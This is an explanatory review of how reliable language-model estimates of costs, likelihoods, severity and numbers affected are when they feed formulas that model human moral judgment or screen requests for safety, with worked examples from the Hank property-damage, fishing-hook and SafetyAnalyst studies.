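# Reliability of language model estimates of harms, probabilities and numbers affected

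## How language models supply numbers to models of moral judgment

A computational model of moral judgment is a formula or procedure that takes the facts of a situation and returns a verdict, often as the probability that people would call an act acceptable. Psychologists build such models to test theories about how people judge, and engineers build them to screen requests to AI systems. Most of these models need numbers, such as the cost of damage, the probability of an injury and the number of people who would suffer it. Because a formula can't take a written scenario as input, researchers had to supply these numbers by hand for each case. Researchers now give the scenario to a language model, ask for the numbers and enter its answers into the formula.

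An *input estimate* is a number, or an ordered label such as "low" or "high", that a language model gives for one quantity in a scenario. A *combination rule* is the formula that turns input estimates into a judgment. Together they form a *hybrid model*, which some researchers call neuro-symbolic. Anyone can inspect and dispute the rule, but the estimates are harder to check because nobody can inspect the language model's workings in the same way.

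### Hank and the neighbour's windows

In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) studied when people think it is fine to break a rule. In their story, a rich stranger offers a man named Hank cash to do something to his neighbour's property without the neighbour's permission. The offer varied from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son instead of paying. Each of 360 participants saw one offer and answered yes or no for each of ten kinds of damage, from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing his house.

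Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) then included the Hank story in MoralExceptQA, a test set they built for *When to Make Exceptions*. It has 148 cases under three rules: 66 about jumping a queue, 54 about damaging property and 28 about a summer camp that forbids children to cannonball into the pool. Each case includes the percentage of surveyed US residents who said breaking the rule was acceptable. Only 3% said Hank could break all the windows for $100, while 87% said he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son. In the queue cases, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first, and fewer than 5% would let a traveller with three hours until his flight skip ahead.

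Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, built hybrid models for these cases. Suppose the stranger offers $1,000 for breaking all the windows. Psychological theory picks out two quantities that matter, the offer and the cost of reversing the damage. The researchers open a fresh chat with GPT-4 (they used an early version), give it the scenario and ask for both values. GPT-4 can copy the offer from the text. The repair cost is another matter, since the story does not mention the price of glass, and here the model has to estimate. A short script then pulls the numbers out of the reply. Where a question calls for a verbal answer, as in the cannonball cases, the script turns "definitely no" into 1 and so on up to 4 for "definitely yes". The numbers for Hank go into this rule:

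p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(offer − β·comp)))

Here p is the predicted probability that a person calls the act acceptable, *offer* is what the stranger pays and *comp* is the cost of undoing the damage. The parameter β is the number of dollars offered that balances one dollar of damage, so p is one half when the offer is β times the cost. γ sets how steeply p changes around that point. The formula uses the exponential function, exp, to convert any difference, however large, into a value between 0 and 1.

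With made-up values of β = 1 and γ = 0.001 per dollar, if GPT-4 estimates the price of the windows at $3,000, the difference is −2,000 and p is 0.12. If it estimates $1,500, p is 0.38. The story and the rule are the same in both cases, but the lower price estimate moves the answer from a clear no to something much closer to a split vote.

The word "comp" means the repair bill in the hybrid model, but in the original Hank study Levine and colleagues used it for the payment an owner would demand to let the damage happen. They asked 100 other people for the minimum the stranger would have to offer and used the 90th percentile of the answers, reasoning that a careful judge wants a sum that would satisfy nearly anybody. The two quantities can differ greatly. A pot of paint restores a blue mailbox, but an owner whose grandfather carved it might want much more than the price of the paint. Researchers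 therefore can't judge whether a language model's figure is right without specifying which quantity they asked for.

The original study also used logarithms, in a regression (a procedure that finds the weights with which some quantities best predict another) of the log-odds of acceptance on the log of the offer and the log of the compensation. Higher offers raised acceptance and higher compensation lowered it, as in the formula above. But if the amounts are read literally as dollars, the formula puts p above one half whenever the offer exceeds the weighted cost, whereas acceptance of a cash offer rarely exceeded one half in the study's data. About 60% of participants rejected every case they saw. So p is best read as a forecast about a population in which many people are not weighing offer against cost.

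### Rules for collective harm and for AI safety

Some acts do no harm when one person does them and a lot of harm when everybody does. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, wrote a story about twenty holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A powerful new hook comes on sale. If fewer than three people use it nothing bad happens, and if more than seven do, the fish are gone by the end of summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. The proposal is that people judge John by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same:

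P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

U(n) is the total utility, roughly the welfare of everyone concerned, when n people do the act, so U(0) is the utility when nobody does it. nᵢ is the number of "interested parties", meaning people who would do the act if they felt morally free to, and U(nᵢ) is the utility if all of them did. The parameter τ sets how strongly a difference between U(0) and U(nᵢ) affects the judgment. The parameter β, which is unrelated to the β in Hank's rule, sets which way people lean when U(0) and U(nᵢ) are equal; a negative value means they lean towards "acceptable".

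Across the fishing story and four similar ones, 76% of the study's participants accepted the act when nobody else was interested, and 44% did when everyone was. If utility stays level in the low-interest version, β has to be about −1.15 to give 76%, and the imagined collapse has to add about 1.39 to the exponent to lower the figure to 44%. In their hybrid version, Kwon and colleagues had GPT-4 supply the number of interested people and the utility consequences. This is easier than pricing windows, because the story states where the harm begins.

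Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, describe a larger system, which decides whether an AI model can safely answer a user's request. A language model first supposes that the AI complies. It lists everyone with a stake in the outcome, then the harmful and beneficial actions that might touch each of them, then the effects of each action. Every effect gets three labels:

- *Likelihood* is low (below a 30% chance), medium (30 to 70%) or high (above 70%).
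- *Extent*, or severity, is minor (isolated, temporary and reversible), significant (reversible with real effort), substantial (widespread, chronic and hard to reverse if reversible at all) or major (systemic, irreversible and catastrophic).
- *Immediacy* is immediate or downstream.

The combination rule adds up the whole tree:

H = Σ(stakeholders) Σ(actions) Σ(effects) γ · W(action) · W(likelihood) · W(extent) · W(immediacy)

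H is the harmfulness score, and the system classes a request as unsafe when H is above zero. Each Σ is a sum over the items named after it. Each W is the weight for a category or label. W(action) depends on the type of harmful action, such as deception or child harm, and the other three weights depend on the labels. The factor γ, which is different from the γ in Hank's rule, contains the discounts for downstream effects and for benefits. Benefits are subtracted. The system has 28 adjustable parameters, 16 of them for types of harmful action.

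Li and colleagues use the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" as an example. The largest harm, damage to the social standing of people at risk of phishing, is rated highly likely and adds 0.21 to the score. Two financial losses of medium likelihood add 0.07 each. Several benefits, mostly better information for businesses and users, subtract 0.13 each. With the smaller items included, the total is −0.05, so the request is narrowly classed as safe. The fitted weights are the same for significant, substantial and major harm, so the difference between 0.21 and 0.07 comes from the likelihood label. If the language model had rated just one of those financial losses highly likely, the score would have risen by about 0.14 and the request would have been classed as unsafe.

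The sum has no term for the number of people affected. "Individuals at risk of phishing attacks" is one stakeholder, whether it covers a village or a continent. Numbers enter indirectly, through words like "isolated" and "widespread" in the definitions of extent and through how finely the language model divides those affected into stakeholders. The length of the stakeholder list varies. On harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed 22 stakeholders on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 11, though on different samples of requests. Multiplying these by the average numbers of actions and effects gives very roughly 490 harmful effects per request for Claude and 130 for Gemini. Because the effects are summed, the length of the list also acts as an input estimate, though no one asked the language model for that number.

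The textbook way to bring in numbers is a plain product:

expected harm = probability × severity × number affected

Multiplying probability, severity and the number of people affected gives 50 for a 1% chance of an injury rated 10 on some scale of badness to 500 people. This product is an idealisation that is useful for thinking about errors, and none of the hybrid models above computes it. It assumes that severity has a true zero and equal steps, so that an injury rated 10 is twice as bad as one rated 5. It also assumes that the harm is the same for everyone and that badness grows in proportion to the number of people affected. SafetyAnalyst comes nearest, since it multiplies a likelihood weight by an extent weight, but it groups likelihoods into bands, so a 31% chance gets the same weight as a 69% chance but a different weight from a 71% chance. The SafetyAnalyst paper warns that adding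 up harms and benefits will not be enough for safe decisions.

### Fixed rules and refitted regressions

The meaning of a good result from a hybrid model depends on who set the parameters and when. Kwon and colleagues tried three arrangements, each more constrained than the last. In the first, GPT-4 proposed the features that matter, chose a format for each answer and rated every scenario, and a linear regression fitted to human judgments set the weight of each rating. The second took the features from psychological theory and kept the regression. In the third, theory also supplied the formula for the queue cases, a network of conditional preferences. No such formula existed for the cannonball cases, so a regression was used instead.

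A regression can compensate for consistent errors of scale in its inputs. If GPT-4 estimates every repair cost at double the true figure, a regression fitted to those estimates halves the weight on cost, leaving its predictions unchanged. A rule with a form and parameters fixed in advance cannot adjust, so the error affects its verdict. Success with a refitted regression therefore shows that the estimates put the cases in a useful order with useful spacing, but not that they are the right size. A formula from theory is a stricter test only if its parameters γ and β are set independently, since tuning them to GPT-4's answers would let them compensate for the same errors. On MoralExceptQA, the theory-driven version and the regression on the same features performed about equally well.

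In SafetyAnalyst, an intermediate case, the form of the sum is fixed, but Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 250 harmful and 250 benign requests, separately for the trees of each language model they compared. If a model uses the label "high" too often, its fitted weights can compensate. The weights don't change after fitting, so they don't correct for any new tendency that appears on a new kind of request.

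### Five tests of an estimate

Calling an estimate "reliable" can mean that it has any of five properties, and an estimate can have one without another. The figures in these cases are invented.

| Test | What it measures | A case that passes it and fails another |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How closely estimates match the ratings people give for the same quantity | People guess $5,000 for the windows, a glazier charges $2,000 and the model answers $5,000: good agreement, poor accuracy |
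| Accuracy | How closely an estimate matches a value that someone can check, whatever people believe | The model answers $2,000 when the question says "repair" and $6,000 when it says "put right": accurate once, but unstable |
| Stability | How little an estimate changes when the same question comes again, or in new words with the same meaning | The model prices a repainted mailbox at $50,000 every time: stable, inaccurate |
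| Coherence | Whether separate probability estimates obey the rules of probability together | The model gives a bleached lawn a 95% chance of dying and a 5% chance of surviving, when most such lawns recover: coherent, inaccurate |
| Scale sensitivity | How much an estimate changes when the size of the harm or the number of people changes | The model rates the total harm of a fishery collapse at 8 out of 10 for twenty families and for twenty thousand: stable, insensitive to scale |

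Scale sensitivity differs from the other four because more of it is not always better. If the combination rule already multiplies by the number of people, estimated severity per person should stay the same as that number grows, or the rule will count the number twice. If the estimate is meant to cover total harm, it should rise with the number of people.

Errors can also be random or systematic. *Random error* varies each time the question is asked, and averaging the answers reduces it. *Systematic error* remains however often the question is repeated or reworded. If a model estimates the cost of a $2,000 repair at $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, its error is only random and the mean is correct, but if it always estimates $4,000, averaging doesn't help. Running a model under a single setting can hide which kind of error it makes. Kwon and colleagues ran GPT-4 with a fixed seed and at temperature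 zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from its choice of words. These settings make an experiment easy to repeat, but getting the same answer again under them is little evidence that the estimate is stable, because rewording the question might have produced a different number.

### Predicting a judgment and advising on a decision

Agreement with people's estimates can conflict with accuracy, and which matters more depends on what the hybrid model is for. Someone who wants to predict what people will say about Hank needs the repair cost that people assume. If they overestimate the price of windows, they will judge him more harshly than the true price warrants, and a model given the true price will predict too mild a judgment. Kwon and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is "too accurate", because some of its estimates were closer to the facts than people's were and, they argue, made its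 predictions of human judgment worse. The combination rule was based on data from people, whose estimates distort the facts in some way that nobody has yet described well.

The same distinction applies to the fishing story. The text specifies the number of users at which harm begins, and the simplest reading is that utility stays flat below that number. Levine and colleagues suspected that readers see it differently, because a person told that the catch collapses with four or more users may doubt that three are safe. A forecast of how the villagers will judge John should use a utility curve that reflects this doubt. A council deciding whether to license the hook needs to know what will happen to the fish, and the villagers' impression of that matters only as a guide to how they will vote.

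SafetyAnalyst's weights reproduce safety labels, which record somebody's judgment, but its purpose is to prevent harm, so it also needs to identify effects that would really occur. In one failure, it analyzed a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants under twelve months and did not identify the physical harm to the infants. Readers who didn't know of the danger might have missed it too, so agreement with them would not have shown that the analysis was correct.

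Many inputs have no true value. Of the scenarios that Kwon and colleagues used, only the fishing and property cases had quantities that anyone could readily check against the facts. Whether a splash would distract children in an art tent was rated on a scale. The severity of a harm usually has no true value either, nor does the payment an owner would demand for a ruined mural. An adviser who needs such a number can only compare an estimate with other people's answers, which may differ greatly. In the Hank study, the sums people named spread so widely that Levine and colleagues had to plot them on a logarithmic scale.

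## Comparing estimates with human ratings and known values

A builder's quote can establish the cost of replacing a set of windows or repainting a front door, so the estimates for Hank's story can be checked directly for accuracy. Kwon and colleagues plotted GPT-4's and people's estimates of the repair cost for each kind of damage against the true cost. GPT-4's estimates correlated strongly with the true costs, while people often guessed too high.

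That is encouraging, but Hank's story has only ten kinds of damage, most of them household jobs with prices that are easy to find online. The model was a GPT-4 version from March 2023, which newer models have since replaced. People's guesses may look too high partly because some people estimated what the owner would demand rather than the repair bill.

In the fishing story, the values to match were the utilities for different numbers of people using the new hook. Kwon and colleagues used two versions, in which the harm started at different numbers of users. GPT-4's estimates followed the expected line in both. People's estimates began to fall as the number of users approached the threshold, which fits Levine and colleagues' suspicion that readers don't trust the threshold. The "true" values are the researchers' own prediction of what the story implies, not measurements of a fish stock. The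 match shows that GPT-4 understood what the story's writers meant, which is easier than forecasting what would happen to a real lake.

### When a correct input makes the prediction worse

Kwon and colleagues argue that inputs can be "too accurate", because true values worsen the predictions of a rule built around people's distorted ones. To test this, let *t* be the true value of an input, *h* the value people have in mind and *f* the combination rule. If the rule describes people well, their judgment is f(h), but a hybrid model with perfect inputs predicts f(t), so its error is f(t) − f(h).

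Suppose we apply Hank's rule again, with the made-up values β = 1 and γ = 0.001 per dollar, to an offer of $3,000. The damage costs $2,000 to repair, but people think it costs $4,000. The rule gives p = 0.27 with their figure and p = 0.73 with the true one, so a model that estimates the cost accurately will predict that most people accept the act, when most will reject it. If the offer is $1 million, both figures give a p very close to 1, and the mistake makes no difference.

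This argument depends on how someone chose β. If people think every repair costs twice what it does, a researcher who fits β using the true costs will get β = 2, and the rule will return 0.27 again, so using the true costs does no damage. Correct inputs make the rule match people's judgments less well when the parameters suit people's estimates and nobody refits them, or when people's errors are uneven. For example, if people think that a $2,000 job and a $4,000 job both cost $4,000, they will judge the two acts alike at every offer, and no value of β can reproduce that from the true costs.

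In the fishing story, the error depends on how close the threshold is, because people's estimates of utility start to fall before the threshold is reached. With the parameter values implied by the original study, the rule gives 76% acceptance if utility stays level, but 61% if people imagine that stopping just short of the threshold already does half as much harm as the full collapse. In that case, a model that treats utility as level would overestimate acceptance by 15 percentage points just below the threshold. It would make no error far below the threshold, where people also see no loss.

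The published results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. On the fishing cases, the predictions had an average error of 0.06 when the rule used people's estimates and 0.13 when it used GPT-4's. But GPT-4 also had to estimate how many people were interested in the hook, so the gap may not come from the utilities. People's estimates may also help because the people who give them read the story much as the people who judge it do. To forecast judgments, a researcher could ask the model what most people would guess the windows cost, rather than the actual cost.

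### InstructGPT's answers in 2022

The studies of GPT-4 and InstructGPT asked for different quantities, so GPT-4's large apparent advance may not reflect better estimation. Jin and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, asked what payment an owner would demand for each kind of damage. They compared the model's answers with those of 100 people and measured the error as the average absolute difference between logarithms, so an answer ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low.

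The error was 0.711 for a broad set of general actions and 1.77 for damage to the neighbour's property. InstructGPT was therefore typically wrong by factors of about 2 and 6 if these are natural logarithms, or about 5 and 59 if they are base-ten logarithms. Jin and colleagues found that the model performed poorly when a question involved several people or when an object had sentimental value. Some of the apparent progress between the two studies may therefore be due to an easier question.

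Jin and colleagues also checked the answers that InstructGPT gave on its way to a verdict:

| Question | InstructGPT correct | Random guessing correct |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm would breaking the rule do? | 54% | 29% |
| How much benefit would it bring? | 50% | 24% |
| Does the act fit the purpose of the rule? | 40% | 37% |

The model therefore did much better than chance at judging harm and benefit, though it was still wrong about half the time. It hardly beat chance at judging purpose. When it discussed gains and losses in its written explanations, it left out 39% of the affected parties on average, such as the people who wait longer when somebody jumps the queue. It described the gains and losses of 58% of the parties incompletely.

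Comparing ratings can't reveal that a model left out a stakeholder, because there is no rating to compare. In a system like SafetyAnalyst, which adds up effects over a list of stakeholders, anyone missing from the list counts as unharmed. A model could rate every listed effect accurately and still greatly underestimate the total harm.

### Approving a label and choosing one

Li and colleagues asked 126 paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, to check SafetyAnalyst's analyses. Each participant saw a request to an AI model, one stakeholder, one harmful or beneficial effect and the labels for that effect. Participants rated how plausible the stakeholder and the effect were on a four-point scale, and judged each label reasonable or not. The analyses came from five large models and a small model that Li and colleagues had trained on the large models' output. The table shows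 the lowest and highest approval rates among these six models, excluding participants who answered "unsure".

| What the workers judged | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the effect is plausible | 54–72% | 49–66% |
| Likelihood label | 68–80% | 60–78% |
| Extent label | 68–82% | 57–68% |
| Immediacy label | 75–81% | 67–79% |

Workers approved most labels for the likelihood and extent of harms, and somewhat fewer of those for benefits. But approving a label is weaker evidence for it than choosing it independently. A worker who thinks a harm has a 60% to 80% chance of happening can accept either "medium" or "high". In the phishing example, the choice between those two labels changed a harm's contribution to the score threefold, so approval from a worker who would accept both doesn't show which contribution is right.

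Workers may approve a likelihood label that most of them would not have chosen. Suppose 100 workers choose a label for themselves, and 30 say low, 40 medium and 30 high. If the 40 who chose "medium" and half of the others call that label reasonable, its approval rate is 70%, about the rate that Li and colleagues found. Seeing a label first may also pull people towards it, and survey respondents have some tendency to say yes. The reported rates cover only the labels that the models chose. Workers could also have judged labels shuffled at random between effects, which would have given a baseline. Approval of 70% is strong evidence that the models choose labels well if random labels get 30%, but weak evidence if they get 65%.

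A "no" doesn't show whether the label was too high or too low. Workers could also say "yes" to a likelihood label without believing in the effect, because "low" is a sensible label for an effect that seems far-fetched. For the small model, workers approved 73% of the likelihood labels, but only 54% of the plausibility ratings for harmful effects were positive.

Li and colleagues suggest that workers may disagree because their values differ. That is a reasonable explanation for disagreement about severity, since people can differ over how bad it is to lose one's reputation. It explains disagreement about likelihood less well, because whether a scam has a 20% or an 80% chance of costing its target money is a factual question, and if two workers give different answers, at least one is wrong.

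### Independent ratings of moral intensity

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate 229 short descriptions of acts on a five-level scale of moral intensity, from −2 to +2. For example, poisoning a neighbour's dog to make it suffer is −2, punching a friend in an argument is −1, drinking orange juice in the gym is 0, returning a lost wallet with the cash inside is +1, and suffering severe burns to save a stranger from a fire is +2. Three people then rated the same acts without seeing the model's labels.

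The model's label equalled the median of the three human labels for 207 acts, or 90%, and was within one level of it for all but one act. Any two of the people gave the same label 89% of the time. These figures don't show that the model agrees with people better than they agree with one another, because the model had to match a median, which removes some individual slips, whereas each person had to match another individual. A fairer comparison would measure how often the model and one of the people each agree with the other two people.

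Most of the model's errors were on acts that the three raters disagreed about. It matched the raters on 187 of the 191 acts where they agreed, but matched their median rating on only 20 of the other 38. The choice of acts probably also raised the model's accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues added 80 acts to fill the two extreme levels, and extreme acts are easier to place than moderate ones. A set of ordinary wrongs that differ only slightly in severity would be a harder test.

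Moral intensity also combines several quantities that a combination rule might need as separate inputs. The instructions told the model to consider the severity of the harm or benefit, the person's intent, how universal the violation or virtue is, and the number and vulnerability of those affected. The label is therefore closer to an overall judgment of a single act than to an estimate of any one input. Correct labels are good evidence that a model can use a coarse moral scale much as people do, but only indirect evidence about its severity estimates, because a model could overrate severity, underrate intent and still choose the right label.

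### Correlation and absolute error

Researchers often report agreement as a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets have an exact straight-line relationship, but every rating in one set could still be far too high. The table below gives invented severity ratings, from 0 to 100, for five injuries. The ratings from each of the three imaginary models have a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings.

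| Injury | People | Close model | High model | Squeezed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruised shin | 16 | 12 | 37 | 33 |
| Sprained ankle | 28 | 36 | 61 | 39 |
| Broken wrist | 40 | 40 | 65 | 40 |
| Concussion | 52 | 44 | 69 | 41 |
| Lost finger | 64 | 68 | 93 | 47 |
| **Correlation with people** | | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Average absolute error** | | 4.8 | 25 | 11.2 |

The high model's ratings are each 25 points above the close model's. The squeezed model's ratings have the right average, but they put a bruised shin and a lost finger only 14 points apart, compared with 48 in people's ratings. With people's ratings, a rule that flags any injury rated above 50 flags the concussion and the lost finger. It flags only the lost finger with the close model's ratings, everything except the bruised shin with the high model's, and nothing with the squeezed model's.

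The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the model's ratings and people's, divides exactly into three parts:

MSE = (m − h)² + (sₘ − sₕ)² + 2·sₘ·sₕ·(1 − r)

Here m and h are the average ratings of the model and of people, sₘ and sₕ are the standard deviations (how widely the ratings spread around their average), and r is the correlation. The first term is the error in level and the second is the error in spread. Only the last term contains the correlation. The high model has an MSE of 657, of which 625 comes from the error in level. The squeezed model has an MSE of 164, of which 156 comes from the error in spread.

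Refitting a regression would correct for estimates that are all shifted by the same amount or squeezed into a narrower range, just as it would correct for a doubling of every repair cost. A study that reports only correlations is therefore most useful for judging hybrid models whose weights researchers fit after collecting the estimates. If the rule is fixed in advance, its designer also needs to know how the average and spread of the estimates compare with those of the human ratings or known values.

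The same thing happens with real ratings. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared people's average ratings of 144 short moral scenarios with those of four language models. The scale ran from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and the 727 human raters were chosen to resemble the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. These ratings are final moral verdicts, so they bear on estimates of severity or likelihood only by analogy.

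GPT-5, in a version from August 2025, had the highest correlation with people's ratings, 0.97, and an MSE of 1.00. Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller model, had the lowest MSE, 0.57. GPT-5's average rating did not differ detectably from people's. If its ratings had also had the same standard deviation s as people's, the formula would give an MSE of 0.06s², and s would have to be about 4 for this to equal 1. On a scale from −4 to 4, a standard deviation of 4 requires half the ratings at each end, so GPT-5's ratings must have been either more or less spread out than people's. The first seems more likely, because Dillion and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave more extreme moral ratings than people did.

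In a second test, on 36 questions about family values from a survey in 32 countries, GPT-4.1 had a higher correlation with national averages than Llama-3.3-70B (0.60 against 0.50) but again a larger MSE (0.43 against 0.34), so the choice between the two models depends on which measure is used.

### How disagreement among raters limits agreement

No single estimate can match people who disagree with each other. How much this matters depends on how many people's ratings go into the average. Suppose a model predicts the true average rating of every scenario perfectly. Its correlation with the averages from a sample of n people will still be only about

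r(max) = s / √(s² + d²/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the true averages across scenarios and d is the standard deviation of individual answers to one scenario. In the Dillion and colleagues data, d was about 1.35 points. If s is 2, an invented but plausible value, the perfect model has a correlation of 0.83 with a single person, 0.93 with the average of three people and more than 0.99 with the average of ninety. A correlation of 0.85 could be close to the best possible result in a study with one rater per case, and would be well short of it in a large survey.

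Dillion and colleagues measured this noise by repeatedly splitting their participants into halves and comparing the average ratings, which differed by 0.23 points on average. The whole sample's average is steadier, and if people answered independently it should be off by about half that difference, or 0.12 points. The models' errors were larger. If they follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the MSEs of 0.57 and 1.00 correspond to typical misses of about 0.6 points for Qwen and 0.8 for GPT-5. Dillion and colleagues rightly warn that a statistically significant difference from the human average may not matter in practice, since the two halves of their own sample also differed significantly. But sampling noise can't account for most of a 0.6-point miss. Whether a miss of that size matters depends on the rule that uses the estimate.

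Disagreement among people limits how often a model can match their individual answers, and this limit is easiest to see when they choose between two options. In a second experiment, which also tested final verdicts, Zhang and colleagues asked 25 participants which of two people was morally better, each described by two acts. In five of the comparisons, one person had done something exceptionally good and something slightly wrong, while the other had done two mildly good things. The language models chose the same person as the majority in all five, but their choices matched only 62% of participants' individual answers. The majorities were so small that no fixed set of choices could have matched more.

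How closely a model matches an average also depends on the population. In the family-values survey, GPT-4.1's MSE was between 0.25 and 0.31 for the United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and Germany, and between 0.59 and 0.84 for Denmark, Taiwan, France, Greece and Japan. Describing individuals to a model did not help much. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the age, sex, education, religion and other details of real respondents and asked it to answer as each of them, but its answers had a correlation of only 0.28 with the real ones. A severity rating that agrees with the average American's may therefore be a poor guide to how a Japanese patient, or a particular American, would rate the same harm.

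When people disagree with each other, a model's estimate can't closely match all of their answers, but it can still be accurate if there is a true value. For example, an estimate of the cost of replacing a window can match the glazier's bill even if people's guesses vary widely. A severity rating has no true value, so the spread of people's ratings may be the most important thing to report alongside the average.

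### Estimates of spread and of the model's own error

A hybrid model could carry this spread forward if the language model supplied it. The usual method is to ask the same question many times and treat the answers as if they came from different people. Dillion and colleagues asked 500 times per scenario and found this method among the worst at reproducing the distribution of human answers. Models usually did better when the researchers asked directly for the standard deviation of people's ratings, or for the share of people who would choose each point on the scale. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real values at 0.53, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. GPT-5's estimates are good enough to distinguish many contested scenarios from uncontested ones, but they are not reliable for any single scenario.

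The models were much worse at judging their own errors. Dillion and colleagues asked the three GPT models to state their confidence in each moral rating from 1 to 7, then checked whether high confidence went with small errors. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.21 for GPT-3.5, a weak relationship in the right direction, and −0.02 for GPT-5, effectively no relationship. For GPT-4o-mini it was 0.20, so its more confident ratings were, if anything, further from people's.

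GPT-5 reported less confidence in scenarios where people's answers varied more, with a correlation of −0.44. So when GPT-5 gives a rating with a confidence of 6 out of 7, people probably agree with each other about that scenario, but the rating may be no closer to their average than a less confident one. GPT-5 also estimated the share of people who would choose each point on the scale, and these estimated distributions were closer to the real ones when its confidence was higher. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, and GPT-4o-mini showed no clear pattern.

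In the survey of family values, Llama-3.3-70B's confidence had a correlation of −0.22 with its error across countries and questions, and GPT-4.1's had almost none. A designer who used stated confidence to set the margin of error on an input estimate would therefore get some help from one model, none from another and misleading margins from a third. It is safer to measure the error on similar cases that people have already rated or can check.

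## Repeating and rewording the question

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its error, so researchers often check an estimate by asking for it again. To check the estimated cost of repairing the windows in Hank's story, for example, a researcher can send the same prompt ten times, which psychologists call a test of *test-retest reliability*. She can also reword "What would it cost to repair the windows?" as "How big would the bill for fixing the windows be?", which tests *parallel-forms reliability*. Or she can change "all the windows" to "one window", which changes the right answer. A good estimate stays stable when she repeats or rewords the question and changes when the question's meaning does.

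In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) requires that paraphrased versions of a prompt keep the same task, content, answer format and amount of reasoning. By this standard, asking for a 1-to-10 rating instead of a 1-to-5 rating isn't a paraphrase, and neither is asking about five scenarios at once instead of one.

### The same prompt again

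Numerical ratings are often consistent when a model is asked the same question again. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), GPT models rated metaphors on how familiar they were, how easily they called up an image and how easy they were to understand. When the researchers sent prompts through the API, which lets software query a model, ratings from two separate sessions correlated above 0.90 for every model and scale. When they used the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o-mini's correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.91.

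Newer models show a similar gap when they judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking had a test-retest reliability of 95.6% through the API and 90.6% through the chat interface. GPT-5.3 Instant had 89.8% and 86.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Estimates from a chat window will probably be less repeatable than those in published API tests.

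Some ratings vary widely when repeated, even through an API. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 11,513 papers three times each from their abstracts. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single scores that comes from consistent differences between papers, was only 0.417. The same model's metaphor ratings had a repeat reliability of 0.98 or better through the API.

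Part of the contrast may come from the things rated rather than the model. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's marks and 0.5231 for error-free marks, so it depended more on the set of answers than on the marker. In Zhu's simulations, the coefficient for a marker who always got 4.72% of verdicts wrong ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed from one another.

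The spread of a set of moral scenarios affects a model's reliability coefficient in the same way, so a study should also report the error in points or dollars.

Averages over many questions repeat better than single answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared the answers of 50 models to three personality-questionnaire items that each appeared twice with identical prompts. Only 70.5% of the pairs matched exactly, and the correlation was 0.55. For a set of 35 repeated items, the models' average scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.915. This does little to help someone building a hybrid model who needs a single estimate, such as the price of particular windows, and has no other items to average it with.

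A model can give consistent answers that are inaccurate. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model inferred people's ratings of an experience from their written comments. Any two runs gave the same rating 87% of the time and correlated at 0.992, but the inferred ratings agreed with people's actual ratings only 67% of the time.

### Temperature zero

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and picking one. The temperature setting controls how it picks. At temperature 1 the model picks each word with its assigned probability, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable word.

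Suppose each price is a single word, and a model gives the windows a 40% chance of costing $2,000, a 35% chance of $3,000 and a 25% chance of $5,000. At temperature 1, the answers vary around a mean of $3,100. At temperature 0, the answer is $2,000 every time, and the output doesn't show that the model gave the other prices a combined probability of 60%. If a rewording moves four percentage points from $2,000 to $3,000, the mean rises by only $40, but the answer at temperature 0 rises by $1,000. Temperature 0 can therefore make an estimate more sensitive to wording, even though the estimate looks steady when the same question is repeated.

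Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's answers fully repeatable. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeat tests even at this setting, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can differ between runs and companies sometimes update models without notice. Messing cites measurements in which accuracy at temperature zero varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

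### Paraphrases and other harmless changes

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in their original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions. The questions have right answers, so at least one of the model's answers to each of these was wrong.

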